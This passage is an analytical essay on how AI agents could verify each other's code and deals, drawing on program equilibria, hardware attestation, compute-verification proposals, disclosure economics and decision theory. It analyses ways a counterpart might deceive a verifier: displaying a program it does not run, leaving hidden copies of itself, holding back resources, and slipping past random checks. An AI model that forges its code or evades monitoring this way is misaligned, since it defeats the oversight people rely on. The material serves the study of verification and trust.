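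An outcome that gives a player less than its security value can't be an equilibrium, because that player could do better by ignoring the other and playing safe. Conversely, any outcome that gives both players at least their security values can be reached in equilibrium. In the merging game, each player submits the plan that produces the outcome and a fallback move that limits the other player to its security value. A player that switches to another plan triggers that fallback and can't gain. In the swapping game, both submit a program that makes the agreed move against its own copy and the punishing move against anything else, as in Tennenholtz's theorem.

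In the disk-sharing game, each agent's security value is 1. If both agents submit the plan "both cooperate" with defection as the fallback, the plans match and each agent gets 3. If the second agent submits any other plan, the first defects and the second gets at most 1.

As with Tennenholtz's theorem, the deal can favor one agent as long as the other gets at least its security value, which is 1. If the first agent defects with probability p and the second always cooperates, the first averages 3 + 2p and the second 3(1 − p). The second therefore gets at least 1 as long as p is no more than two thirds, and at that limit the first averages about 4.33. If the first always defected and the second always cooperated, the second would get 0, so this is not an equilibrium of either game.

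### Conditions on random moves

The result assumes that players can choose their moves at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If one player has to show its coin first, the other can always win. If both can toss their coins, each can guarantee an average of 0, and it no longer matters who chooses a strategy first. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that, when players can randomize, the order doesn't matter in any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

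Without random moves, merging supports exactly the outcomes that give each player at least what it could get by moving second. Swapping also supports all of these, but it can't support any outcome that gives a player less than it could get by moving first. The participants left open whether swapping supports outcomes that fall between these two limits.

Players may also need to coordinate their random choices. Suppose the two data-centre agents both want a fast network link tonight. If exactly one uses it, that agent gains 4, and otherwise neither gains anything. If one coin toss decides who gets the link, each gains 2 on average. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide whether to use the link, exactly one does so half the time, and each gains only 1 on average.

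One participant found that the swapping game can produce a shared coin toss. Both agents submit the same program, but each includes a randomly chosen 0 or 1. The programs add the two numbers, and the first agent gets the link if the total is even. Otherwise, the second gets it. If either agent chooses at random, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so neither gains by choosing differently. But the agents must submit their programs at the same time, because an agent that saw the other's number first could pick its own to win. If they can't, they need a cryptographic method to fix both numbers before revealing either.

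The merging game as first defined doesn't let players correlate their moves, because its plans specify each player's move separately. The participants changed it so that a plan could assign probabilities to pairs of moves, such as an even chance of "only the first agent uses the link" and "only the second does". The two games then support the same outcomes.

The equivalence helps a verifier that faces an opaque counterpart. If the two can build a joint machine, the counterpart doesn't have to write a readable version of itself. They only have to agree on a program for the machine, which might be a few lines long for the disk deal, and the neural network can stay unreadable until it gives up the disks. But both games assume that the submitted program or plan determines the moves, so the result establishes what agents could achieve if the code shown were the code that runs, and gives no reason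 to think it would be.

### What the joint machine would run

Dai first suggested that the joint machine would pursue a weighted average of the two agents' goals. Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave two examples in which an agent would refuse such a merger.

In one example, an AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% made into staples. Each gets 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war. A machine that maximised the sum of their payoffs would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, and the AI with the other goal would get nothing. If that AI knew the probabilities beforehand, it would refuse to merge. It might agree to a machine that tossed a coin and then pursued the winner's goal. But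 tossing a coin never has a higher expected payoff than pursuing the better of the two goals, so they would have to build a machine that does something other than maximise expected payoffs.

The other example involves beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs know this, so they refuse to merge.

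Both examples show that the agents have to bargain over the joint machine's program, which can contain coin tosses or different rules for different situations. Neither counts against joint machines in general. Dai later preferred to model such agreements with cooperative game theory, which covers deals the parties can enforce, because it ensures that each AI has enough reason to merge.

### Who transfers first

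After building the joint machine, the agents still have to hand over their resources. If one agent goes first, the other could keep its disks and exploit a machine built to cooperate.

Freeman's procedure has the same problem when each agent rebuilds itself separately. A critic argued that neither replacement can safely commit to the deal until it has confirmed that the other agent's replacement is in control, so one of them has to go first. The critic compared committing at the same time to two people on the telephone agreeing to hang up on the count of three. The critic proposed that each replacement keep its predecessor's values and ways of deciding, and add only a promise that takes effect once the other agent has also been replaced. An agent that goes first then risks only the resources it uses to rebuild itself.

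Dai's solution was to program the joint machine to handle a failed transfer. If B doesn't transfer its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have. If A doesn't, it acts as B would have. It carries out the deal only if both transfer their resources.

Dai had worked out a simple case after a sceptic asked for a model that someone could program. Each player sends a text to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different text. Each player may then hand its resources to its machine, which makes the player's moves from then on. Suppose both data-centre agents submit the program "cooperate if both agents have transferred their disks, otherwise defect".

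| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Transfers | 3, 3 |
| Transfers | Keeps its disks and defects | 1, 1 |
| Keeps its disks and defects | Transfers | 1, 1 |
| Keeps its disks and defects | Keeps its disks and defects | 1, 1 |

Neither agent loses by transferring first, and neither gains by holding back.

The program is this simple because either agent would defect if the deal fell through. To act as A would in a more complicated deal, the machine might need A's whole decision procedure. If A is an opaque network, the machine would then have to contain that network, and B would need a proof that the network can't take control once both sides have transferred. The toy program described earlier needed a similar proof.

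Some participants suggested transferring resources gradually, so that neither side risks much at once. The critic replied that each instalment can still be lost to treachery, and that a method protecting every instalment would also make a single transfer safe. Some assets, such as legal privileges and obligations to others, can't be transferred in instalments.

### Making sure that both sides know

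Two agents that have both been honestly rebuilt may still disagree about whether their deal holds. One participant imagined secretly tampering with the channel so that his own program received a slightly garbled copy of the other's. His program would be exactly the code he had shown, but it would fail to recognize the other program as a partner and would defect, while the other would recognize his and cooperate.

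Dai suggested that each program could ask the other what it had concluded, since both were built to answer honestly. But the cheat could arrange to miss the answer. Confirming receipt doesn't help, because the confirmation can go missing too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive.

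Dai replied with a protocol for two programs whose owners can cut the channel but can't read or alter the messages. The programs take turns sending a 0 or a 1 and try to exchange a fixed number of 1s before a deadline. Each mixes in 0s at random, so the owners can't tell how many 1s have been exchanged. To cheat, an owner has to cut the channel after one program has reached the target but before the other has. The chance of guessing this moment falls towards zero as the target rises. A joint machine seems to avoid the problem, because it can check directly whether it controls both sets of disks.

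### How far real attestation goes

In attestation, a machine produces evidence of what it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the state of the field as of a May 2026 meeting, where more than 100 researchers and engineers looked for ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without handing over the systems themselves. The table lists four methods they discussed.

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier still has to trust | Main difficulty |
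|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, which uses security features built into chips | The expected model and code are running, and nobody has tampered with them | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage its keys | Sophisticated physical attacks, and models too large for current versions |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its secret contents | A particular model produced a particular output | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Historically many orders of magnitude slower than running the model |
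| Recomputation on another machine | The model gives the recorded outputs for the recorded inputs | The records and the second machine | The same input doesn't always give exactly the same output |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | The sensors and whoever installed them | Noisy, coarse readings |

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. Such a signature would answer the critic's example of the false GPT-5, because knowing the weights would not be enough to forge it.

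A signature wouldn't be enough for the disk deal, though, because it could show that a certain network had produced the command "open the disks" but not that the disks had opened. Attestation would be more useful if the agents applied it to the small computer that controls access to the disks. That computer could run the short program that the verifier has checked and ignore any other instructions until morning. Its program would also be small enough to avoid the limits on large models.

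The verifier would still have to trust whoever made the chip. This is a serious weakness when the counterpart owns the machine and can open it, or has influence over its manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations produced inside a data centre are probably not enough on their own if a hostile state controls the building.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rival states that have no chip that they all trust. Each state treats every chip it didn't make as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

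1. Devices attached to the network cables record the data passing between the machines in a data centre.
2. The owner keeps the records. The verifier receives only a signed hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
3. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the owner has to produce them.
4. Isolated computers repeat the recorded work and report only what the two sides have agreed to reveal.

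Several simple processors from different supply chains calculate the hashes and check one another, so no single manufacturer can corrupt the result. But this scheme relies on guards and inspections instead of trust in chips. Someone has to watch who enters the building, what they touch, how the cables run and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. This is close to Freeman's idea, except that the monitoring is continuous.

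Random checks work better against prolonged cheating than against a single betrayal. Suppose the verifier examines 1% of the records. A counterpart that has to run 500 forbidden computations has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. If it needs only one, it escapes 99% of the time. Closing the disks takes a single command, so the first data-centre agent would need to check every change to the access rules.

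The checks also happen after the fact, so they can only deter cheating. Cankaya relies on a principle from cryptography that an agent has no incentive to cheat when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. In the disk-sharing game, betraying a cooperator gains 2. If the checks catch half of all betrayals, the penalty must be more than 4 to deter them. Agents that will never meet again can't impose such a penalty on each other unless they arrange something beforehand, such as a deposit. A cheat might also blame a mismatched hash on a hardware fault, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies.

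The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* builds on this proposal with a design called the Glass Perimeter. Splitters on the optical fibres that enter and leave a data centre give each party a copy of everything that passes through, which each processes on its own computers. The design is at an early stage, but its author expects the remaining work to be mostly engineering, with no fundamental breakthrough needed.

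### Hidden copies and resources held back

Attestation and monitored construction both concern a machine that the verifier knows about. But an agent that shuts down in front of witnesses may have left a copy of itself elsewhere or kept back some of its resources. A participant in the 2009 discussion added that the agent might have allies. To be sure that A has handed over control, B needs a way to trust everyone who owes A allegiance.

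Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the equivalent problem for states into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing. The second task means accounting for all use of known data centres and confirming that there are no hidden ones.

A verifier could test the memory of machines it knows about. Mauricio Baker outlined a proposal of this kind at the 2026 workshop. In one version of such a test, the verifier sends enough random data to fill a machine's memory, then demands randomly chosen parts of it back at short notice. If the machine answers correctly and has no outside help, it has no room left for a hidden program. The verifier has to know how much memory the machine has, and the test can't find undeclared machines.

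Baker and colleagues rely partly on people to find hidden data centres. Employees could report violations or contradict one another in interviews, and intelligence agencies could search for suspicious sites. The technical methods, which would oversee chips directly, could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The report covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A hidden copy of an agent might need far less computing power, and an AI acting alone has no employees who could expose it.

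How much a hidden copy matters depends on the deal. If a joint machine has sole control of the disks until morning, a hidden copy of the second agent can't close them, however many other computers it has. The verifier needs to inspect only the disks and whatever can control them. A merger meant to cover everything two agents own is far more vulnerable. A counterpart could hand over 90% of its resources, let the joint machine serve half of its goals, and leave a hidden copy to pursue all of its goals with the remaining 10%. A promise not to attack the first agent's network is even more vulnerable, because one hidden copy with an internet connection is enough to break it.

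## When a cooperative party gains by accepting the demand

With the payoffs used so far, the counterpart gains 2 from the deal, but it may still do better to refuse the demand. The rewrite uses resources whether or not the new code passes, and the counterpart can't take back what a rival has learned by reading that code.

### What the counterpart pays and what it gets

The following model is an original illustration and doesn't come from the literature. It uses three quantities:

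- q is the chance that the rewritten code passes the check. Even an honest program may fail, because a sound check can be incomplete.
- c is the cost of rewriting, including any abilities the counterpart loses.
- L is the exposure loss, which is what the counterpart expects to lose because the verifier has read its code. It depends mainly on how much code the verifier sees.

If the counterpart refuses, both sides keep their disks shut and it gets 1. If it accepts and its code passes, it gets 3. If it accepts and its code fails, the disks stay shut and it gets 1. It pays c and L in either case, so accepting is worth on average

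3q + 1(1 − q) − c − L = 1 + 2q − c − L.

This is more than 1 when q(3 − 1) > c + L. Suppose q is 0.9, c is 0.2 and L is 0.4. The left side is 1.8 and the right side is 0.6, so the counterpart accepts and gets 2.2 on average. If L were 1.7, the right side would be 1.9 and the counterpart would refuse, even though the deal itself would be as good as before.

The calculation assumes that the rewritten program keeps its disks shut when it fails the check. A program that opened them regardless would get 0 if the verifier rejected it. With c + L at 0.6, the counterpart would then need a chance of passing above 0.53, instead of 0.3. The counterpart therefore has good reason to choose a program that protects itself, such as CIMCIC or the toy routine for the disk deal.

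The verifier can make acceptance more attractive by publishing its check. The counterpart can then test its new code in private and show it only if it passes. It still loses c if the rewrite fails, but it avoids the exposure loss. The condition for accepting becomes q(2 − L) > c. In the example where L is 1.7, the left side is 0.27 and c is 0.2, so the counterpart now accepts.

### Why opposed goals drop out

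The condition doesn't include the verifier's payoff or the counterpart's wider aims. An agent trying to drive the first company out of business also prefers 3 − c to 1, if it loses nothing by exposure. Opposed goals change the comparison only if they increase L, which they may do because a hostile reader has more reason to use what it learns.

The payoffs have to include everything the counterpart cares about. Suppose it dislikes the verifier's success enough to subtract s times the verifier's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3s to it and mutual defection 1 − s, so it gains 2(1 − s) from a deal to cooperate. If s is one half, it gains 1 and will still accept a rewrite that lowers its payoff by less than that. If s is 1, it gains nothing, and no rewriting demand can work. The argument therefore covers only counterparts that would still gain from the deal, which excludes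 any that want to hurt the verifier as much as they want to help themselves.

### When forging pays better

The counterpart could also display a program that it doesn't intend to run. Let f be the chance that this deceives the verifier. A forger gets 5 instead of 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. If forging reduces the payoff by c, as honest rewriting does, the forger's expected payoff is 1 + 4f − c. The forger has no exposure loss, because the displayed code isn't its own.

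If honest rewriting involves no exposure loss either, forging is better when 4f > 2q, or f > q/2. With q at 0.9, an honest rewriter would switch to forging if it had more than a 45% chance of getting away with it. Only the honest party suffers an exposure loss, so a loss of L lowers this threshold by L/4, to 35% when L is 0.4. A verifier that asks to see more code than it needs therefore gives the counterpart a stronger motive to cheat.

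This temptation affects any counterpart that cares only about its own payoff, even one that would have kept an honest deal. Monitored construction or a deposit can reduce it. If the forger forfeited a deposit worth 2, a successful forgery would bring 3, the same as honesty. Forging would then be better only if a false program were more likely to pass than a true one.

### Whether the verifier would really refuse

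The counterpart has no reason to rewrite itself if the verifier will drop its demand and deal anyway. As calculated earlier, the verifier gains by dealing with opaque code whenever the chance that the counterpart is a conditional cooperator exceeds one third.

Suppose there are 100 opaque counterparts, of which 60 are conditional cooperators and 40 always defect. The verifier knows these numbers but can't tell which is which. It gets an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by dealing with all of them, so it would rather deal than refuse. The cooperators can predict that they will get 3 without rewriting themselves, so they ignore the demand.

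Now suppose that 45 of the cooperators rewrite their code and pass. Only 15 of the 55 counterparts that are still opaque, about 27%, are cooperative. Dealing with them without reading their code would bring the verifier an average of 0.82, so its best reply is now to refuse them. The remaining 15 cooperators get 1 if they stay opaque and 3 − c − L if they rewrite. With c + L at 0.6, rewriting gets them 2.4, so they rewrite too.

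The tipping point comes when 40 cooperators rewrite themselves, which leaves 20 cooperators among the other 60 counterparts, or one third. If fewer rewrite, the verifier prefers to deal with the rest without reading their code, and if more do, it prefers to refuse them. The pool therefore has two stable equilibria.

| | Nobody rewrites and the verifier deals unread | All 60 cooperators rewrite and the verifier refuses opaque code |
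|---|---|---|
| Verifier, on average | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Each conditional cooperator | 3 | 2.4 |
| Each defector | 5 | 1 |

(There is also an unstable equilibrium at the tipping point, where the verifier deals with 70% of opaque counterparts at random.)

The verifier prefers the equilibrium with rewriting, and the cooperators prefer the one without. A verifier that can commit itself in advance can get the equilibrium it prefers by publishing a program that never deals with unread code and that it can't later change. Every cooperator then does best to rewrite itself. DupocBot is a commitment of this kind. Without one, the outcome depends on what the cooperators expect of each other, because a cooperator that expects the others to stay opaque also expects the verifier to give in.

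However, commitment can leave a verifier worse off. A committed verifier gets 3 from each counterpart that complies and 1 from each of the rest, so it must have more than 40 comply to beat the 1.8 it would average by dealing with everyone without reading their code. If only 30 of the cooperators were able to rewrite themselves, it would average 1.6.

If the 40 defectors were capable agents that defected only because they gained by it, they would also prefer 2.4 to 1. All 100 counterparts would then rewrite themselves, and a committed verifier would do better still, getting 3 from each. The verifier doesn't need to commit itself in pools it would refuse anyway. It would refuse a pool with only 30 cooperators, because dealing would bring an average of 0.9. If it lost 97 when betrayed, as in an earlier example, it would refuse even a pool with 97 cooperators, so the threat to refuse is most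 believable where betrayal would do the most damage.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have asked a similar question about whether a seller who knows how good a product is, and can prove it, will tell buyers the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie on the label but may leave it vague. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They conclude that a box without a label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number.

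Economists call this unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it as starting with the firm that has the best news. That firm discloses its news, so silence comes to mean that a firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Because the salesman can always disclose everything, no report in equilibrium leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the whole truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Every report therefore reveals all that matters to the buyer.

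The buyer in this proof always acts in its own interest after hearing the salesman's report. Milgrom used this condition to rule out a buyer who resolves to ignore every report, since no one would keep that resolution after seeing precise and useful information. The same condition undermines the verifier's threat to refuse unread code in the pool of 60 cooperators and 40 defectors. A verifier acting in its own interest will deal with unread code until enough cooperators have rewritten themselves.

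Apple sellers all disclose, but the cooperators in the pool may all stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) attributes full disclosure in the classic models to the fact that every group of sellers that buyers can't tell apart contains one that would strictly prefer to stand out. For example, a seller with a full box gets a higher price by disclosing it. But a cooperator that the verifier accepts unread already gets 3, and a rewrite would reduce that to 2.4. The verifier either deals or doesn't, so a counterpart gains nothing by proving that it is better than average. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that discreteness in such games may prevent full unravelling and let the sender withhold some information.

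Costs can also stop the process partway. Suppose labelling a box costs as much as ten apples, and every number of apples is equally likely. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples then leave their boxes unlabelled. Buyers expect about ten apples in an unlabelled box and pay for that many, which is also what a seller with 20 would have left after paying for the label. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia showed in 1983 that more sellers stay silent when the fixed cost is higher. Verrecchia later found that fewer stay silent when their information is more precise, because withholding it harms them more.

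For firms, part of the cost comes from how competitors use the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings. The exposure loss is a cost of disclosing proprietary information in this sense.

Unravelling can also fail if some parties have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes as a common theme of the research. Some honest counterparts may likewise be unable to rewrite themselves. If 25 of the 60 cooperators can't, then after the other 35 have rewritten themselves, 25 of the remaining 65 counterparts, or 38%, are cooperative. That is enough for the verifier to deal with them without reading their code, so the other 35 had no reason to rewrite themselves. If the verifier can't commit to refusing unreadable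 code, the demand can work in this pool only if fewer than 20 cooperators are unable to comply.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu combine the two obstacles in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026). In their model, each sender privately knows its own cost of disclosure, which is infinite if it is unable to disclose. The receiver can't tell whether a silent sender has bad news or a high cost. They show that, contrary to a common belief, a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, and that there can be several equilibria. They propose selecting the equilibrium in which silent senders get the best price.

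In the pool, the same rule would select the equilibrium in which nobody rewrites. The cooperators could correctly point out that if they all stay silent, a silent counterpart is 60% likely to be cooperative. The model is about firms and investors, so this is only an analogy. But it suggests that a verifier that can't commit itself shouldn't expect silence to be evidence that a counterpart is uncooperative just because the verifier would like it to be.

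Silence is also hard to interpret when the audience doesn't know what the silent party wants. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) analysed sellers who may lose from a sale. A buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether the seller has bad news and wants the sale, or has good news and doesn't want it. Similarly, a counterpart may stay opaque because it has no use for extra disk space, which is little evidence about whether it would keep a deal.

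### Where decision theories disagree

A counterpart can justify accepting the demand with ordinary causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. If the counterpart rewrites its code before the verifier reads it, the rewrite causes the verifier to cooperate, so the theory can endorse it whenever the counterpart gains more from that cooperation than it loses by the change. But the rewritten program must leave no choice for later, because once the verifier's move is fixed, a causal decision theorist would rather keep the disks shut and get 5 than open them and get 3.

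The main decision theories disagree when the other party has already acted on a prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

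Once the agent reaches the city, paying no longer has any good effects, so under causal decision theory the agent shouldn't pay. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had done. It shouldn't pay under this theory either, because an agent already in the city would learn from paying only that it was $1,000 poorer. An agent that knows it follows one of these theories can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert.

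Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. The driver's prediction also depends on that procedure, so the agent pays. If the driver is equally accurate about everyone, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for agents who would refuse.

The same disagreement can arise over the disks if the verifier doesn't wait for a rewrite. Suppose it studied the counterpart last week, predicted whether it would keep the deal, and set its own access rules accordingly. The table shows whether the counterpart then keeps the deal, assuming the prediction is very reliable and any rewrite takes few resources. The last two rows follow Yudkowsky and Soares's answers to Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already either filled a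 closed box or left it empty.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier will decide after reading the rewritten code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The verifier has decided, and the counterpart doesn't know how | No | Yes | Yes |
| The counterpart can see that the verifier's disks are open | No | No | Yes |

The demand to rewrite is useful partly because it puts the parties in the situation where all three theories agree. It also lets a causal decision theorist prepare for later predictions. It would willingly bind itself before a predictor studies it, and would even stop using causal decision theory for future dilemmas of this kind. But it would keep using the theory wherever the prediction had already been made. If the verifier's copy of the agent's code dates from last week, a rewrite today can't affect what the verifier concluded from that copy.

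*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that a causal decision theorist treats predictions of its act as fixed while it considers different acts, even when the predictor has direct access to its decision process. A verifier that reads code has this access. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that their theory is inconsistent over time and hold that this is rational. Functional decision theory has its own problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. It requires an agent to consider what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output than it does, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

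The disagreement also affects the verifier's threat. A verifier that follows causal decision theory has to commit to refusing before the counterparts decide, or it will give in to the pool of 60 cooperators. One that follows functional decision theory could refuse without committing in advance, if enough counterparts base their decisions on accurate predictions of what it will do. But they can only make such predictions if they can read the verifier or know it well.

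### Asking for a check and asking for better terms

A verifier that can credibly refuse to deal can demand more than a check. It could insist on one of the lopsided deals described earlier, in which the counterpart always opens its disks while the verifier keeps its own shut with probability p. With c + L at 0.6, the counterpart still gains by accepting if p is below about 0.47, compared with two thirds when c + L is zero. As p approaches 0.47, the verifier gets about 3.9 and the counterpart gains almost nothing.

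The counterpart can tell a demand for checkability from a demand for better terms by what each would change. To meet a demand for checkability alone, the counterpart only needs a program that provably does what the parties had already agreed to do. This changes what the verifier knows, but not how often either side opens its disks. A demand for better terms would change what the parties do, and the verifier could make it even if the counterpart's code were already perfectly clear.

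Even a demand for checkability and nothing else doesn't settle who bears the burden of meeting it. In the model so far, the counterpart bears all of it and gets 2.4, while the verifier gets 3. They could share the burden by letting the counterpart keep its disks shut 12% of the time while the verifier always opens its own. Each would then average 2.64.

The verifier has to offer the counterpart a larger share when the counterpart would lose more from the rewrite than it would gain from a deal on even terms. Suppose c + L is 2.5. On even terms, the counterpart would get 0.5 by accepting, so it would refuse, and both sides would get 1. If the verifier let it keep its disks shut 40% of the time, the counterpart would average 3.8 − 2.5 = 1.3 and the verifier 1.8, so both would do better than if the counterpart refused.

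### When both sides make demands

In practice, each data-centre agent will want to check the other. If each gives up 0.6 to become readable and both pass the check, each gets 2.4, so mutual demands needn't prevent a deal. If both use the toy routine for the disk deal, neither has to trust the other first.

The agents may still disagree about which check to use, because each will prefer the format that burdens it least. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this sort of conflict with an example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both employers get 0. Each employer may think the other's program is likely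 to give way, and so submit a program that always insists on that employer's favourite time. If both do this, the assistants fail to agree and there is no meeting.

The proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It has a default way of playing, such as insisting on its favourite time, and a rule for improving on bad outcomes.

1. The program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too.
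2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If both programs' rules propose the same replacement for that outcome, one that leaves neither side worse off, they play the replacement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Here both rules might replace a failure to agree with the third meeting time, which gives each employer 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who are sure that others won't punish them for renegotiating always have some program of this kind that they don't expect to lose by using. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling example. Renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum in general, so the players may still fight over the rest of the gains.

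The two data-centre agents could use the same method to settle on a neutral format for their proofs. But the method assumes that each program can read the other precisely and recognise that the other follows the renegotiation template, so it can't help a verifier persuade an opaque agent to become readable.

### Bargaining and extortion

Some participants in the forum discussions about merging AIs divided every conflict into two problems. The parties have to bargain over which of the outcomes that would be good for both to choose, and then prevent cheating. One participant thought AIs could prevent cheating fairly easily but that bargaining was hard. The participant had seen many failed attempts to find a fair way to choose, and thought the hardest part was defining the difference between bargaining and extortion.

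One possible test is whether the verifier threatens to make the counterpart worse off than if they had no dealings. Refusing to share disks leaves the counterpart with 1, the payoff from no deal, so the counterpart would never give up more than it gains from the deal to avoid a refusal. But suppose the verifier threatened to attack the counterpart's network unless it rewrote its code, and an attack would leave the counterpart with −2 and the verifier with 0. The counterpart would then prefer to comply even if rewriting lowered its payoff by almost 5, more than twice what it gains from the deal.

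The test depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the parties may disagree about that. In the pool of 60 cooperators and 40 defectors, the verifier would have dealt with everyone without reading their code if it hadn't committed to refusing. A cooperator could argue that its normal payoff is 3 and that the verifier is threatening to reduce it to 1. If nobody complied, carrying out the threat would lower the verifier's own payoff by an average of 0.8 per counterpart, so the refusal resembles extortion in that respect too. The verifier could reply that nobody is entitled to have a stranger open its disks without a check.

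Some agents may refuse on principle to give in to extortion. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents using functional decision theory resist it in blackmail dilemmas. If such an agent regards the demand as extortion and the verifier has bound itself to refuse, both end up with a payoff of 1, even though each would have gained from an honest check. The verifier can make this less likely by keeping the terms even and offering to share the burden of the rewrite, since an extorter would have no reason to help with it.

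## How much of the code has to be shown

An honest counterpart that would pass the check may still refuse it because of what else the verifier would learn. This exposure loss was a single number in the acceptance condition, but it has several sources.

### What a reader can do with someone else's code

Showing code can reveal a security flaw. Suppose the second data-centre agent hands over its complete program, and there is a 5% chance that the first agent will find a flaw and use it to do damage worth 40. The expected loss from exposure is 0.05 × 40 = 2. If the rewrite reduces the second agent's payoff by another 0.2, a deal worth 3 leaves it with 3 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 it would get with no deal.

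Code can also reveal how badly an agent needs the deal. Suppose the second agent wants to rent disk space instead of swapping it. The space is worth 10 to its company if there is an urgent job to run and 4 otherwise, and the first agent puts the chance of an urgent job at 30%. The second agent will always accept a price of 4, while a price of 10 would bring the first agent only 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the first agent charges 4. If the second agent has an urgent job, it gains 6. But if its code shows that the job is urgent, the first agent will charge 10. The second agent then gains nothing from the rental and loses the 0.2 it spent on the rewrite. *From Design to Disclosure* describes this as the usual result when one party sets the terms. Once that party learns the other's private information, it chooses terms that leave the other only just willing to accept.

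Even a very short program can leak information of this kind. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) gives the example of a seller who posts the most profitable price for a product. A buyer who knows what the seller believes about buyers can work out the seller's costs from the price. If the seller thinks a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the product costs k to make, the most profitable price is (100 + k)/2, so a price of 70 reveals that k is 40. A legible delegate that haggles has the same problem, because its code contains the limits its principal set.

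### Leaving out what the proof doesn't need

The simplest way to show less is to leave out whatever the proof doesn't depend on. In the toy program for the disk deal, a short routine opens the disks, and a proof shows that the neural network can't interfere with it. If the proof holds no matter what numbers the network contains, the second agent can leave those numbers out of the program it hands over. The first agent then learns nothing about the knowledge or goals stored in the network.

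This works because the promise concerns a few lines of code. Whether the second agent keeps a promise not to attack the first agent's network may instead depend on what the second agent's neural network has learned. In that case, no proof could hold for every possible set of numbers in the neural network, so the second agent needs another way to protect its own numbers.

### Disclosure on condition that the reader won't exploit it

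*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds disclosure to games in which each agent submits a device that can commit it to an action, depending on what the other's device commits to. The device can also disclose the agent's private information on the same sort of condition. The second data-centre agent might submit "disclose my code if the other device rules out attacking my network, then open the disks if it opens its own". If the first agent's device meets the condition, the security flaw no longer matters, and the second agent gets 2.8 instead of 0.8.

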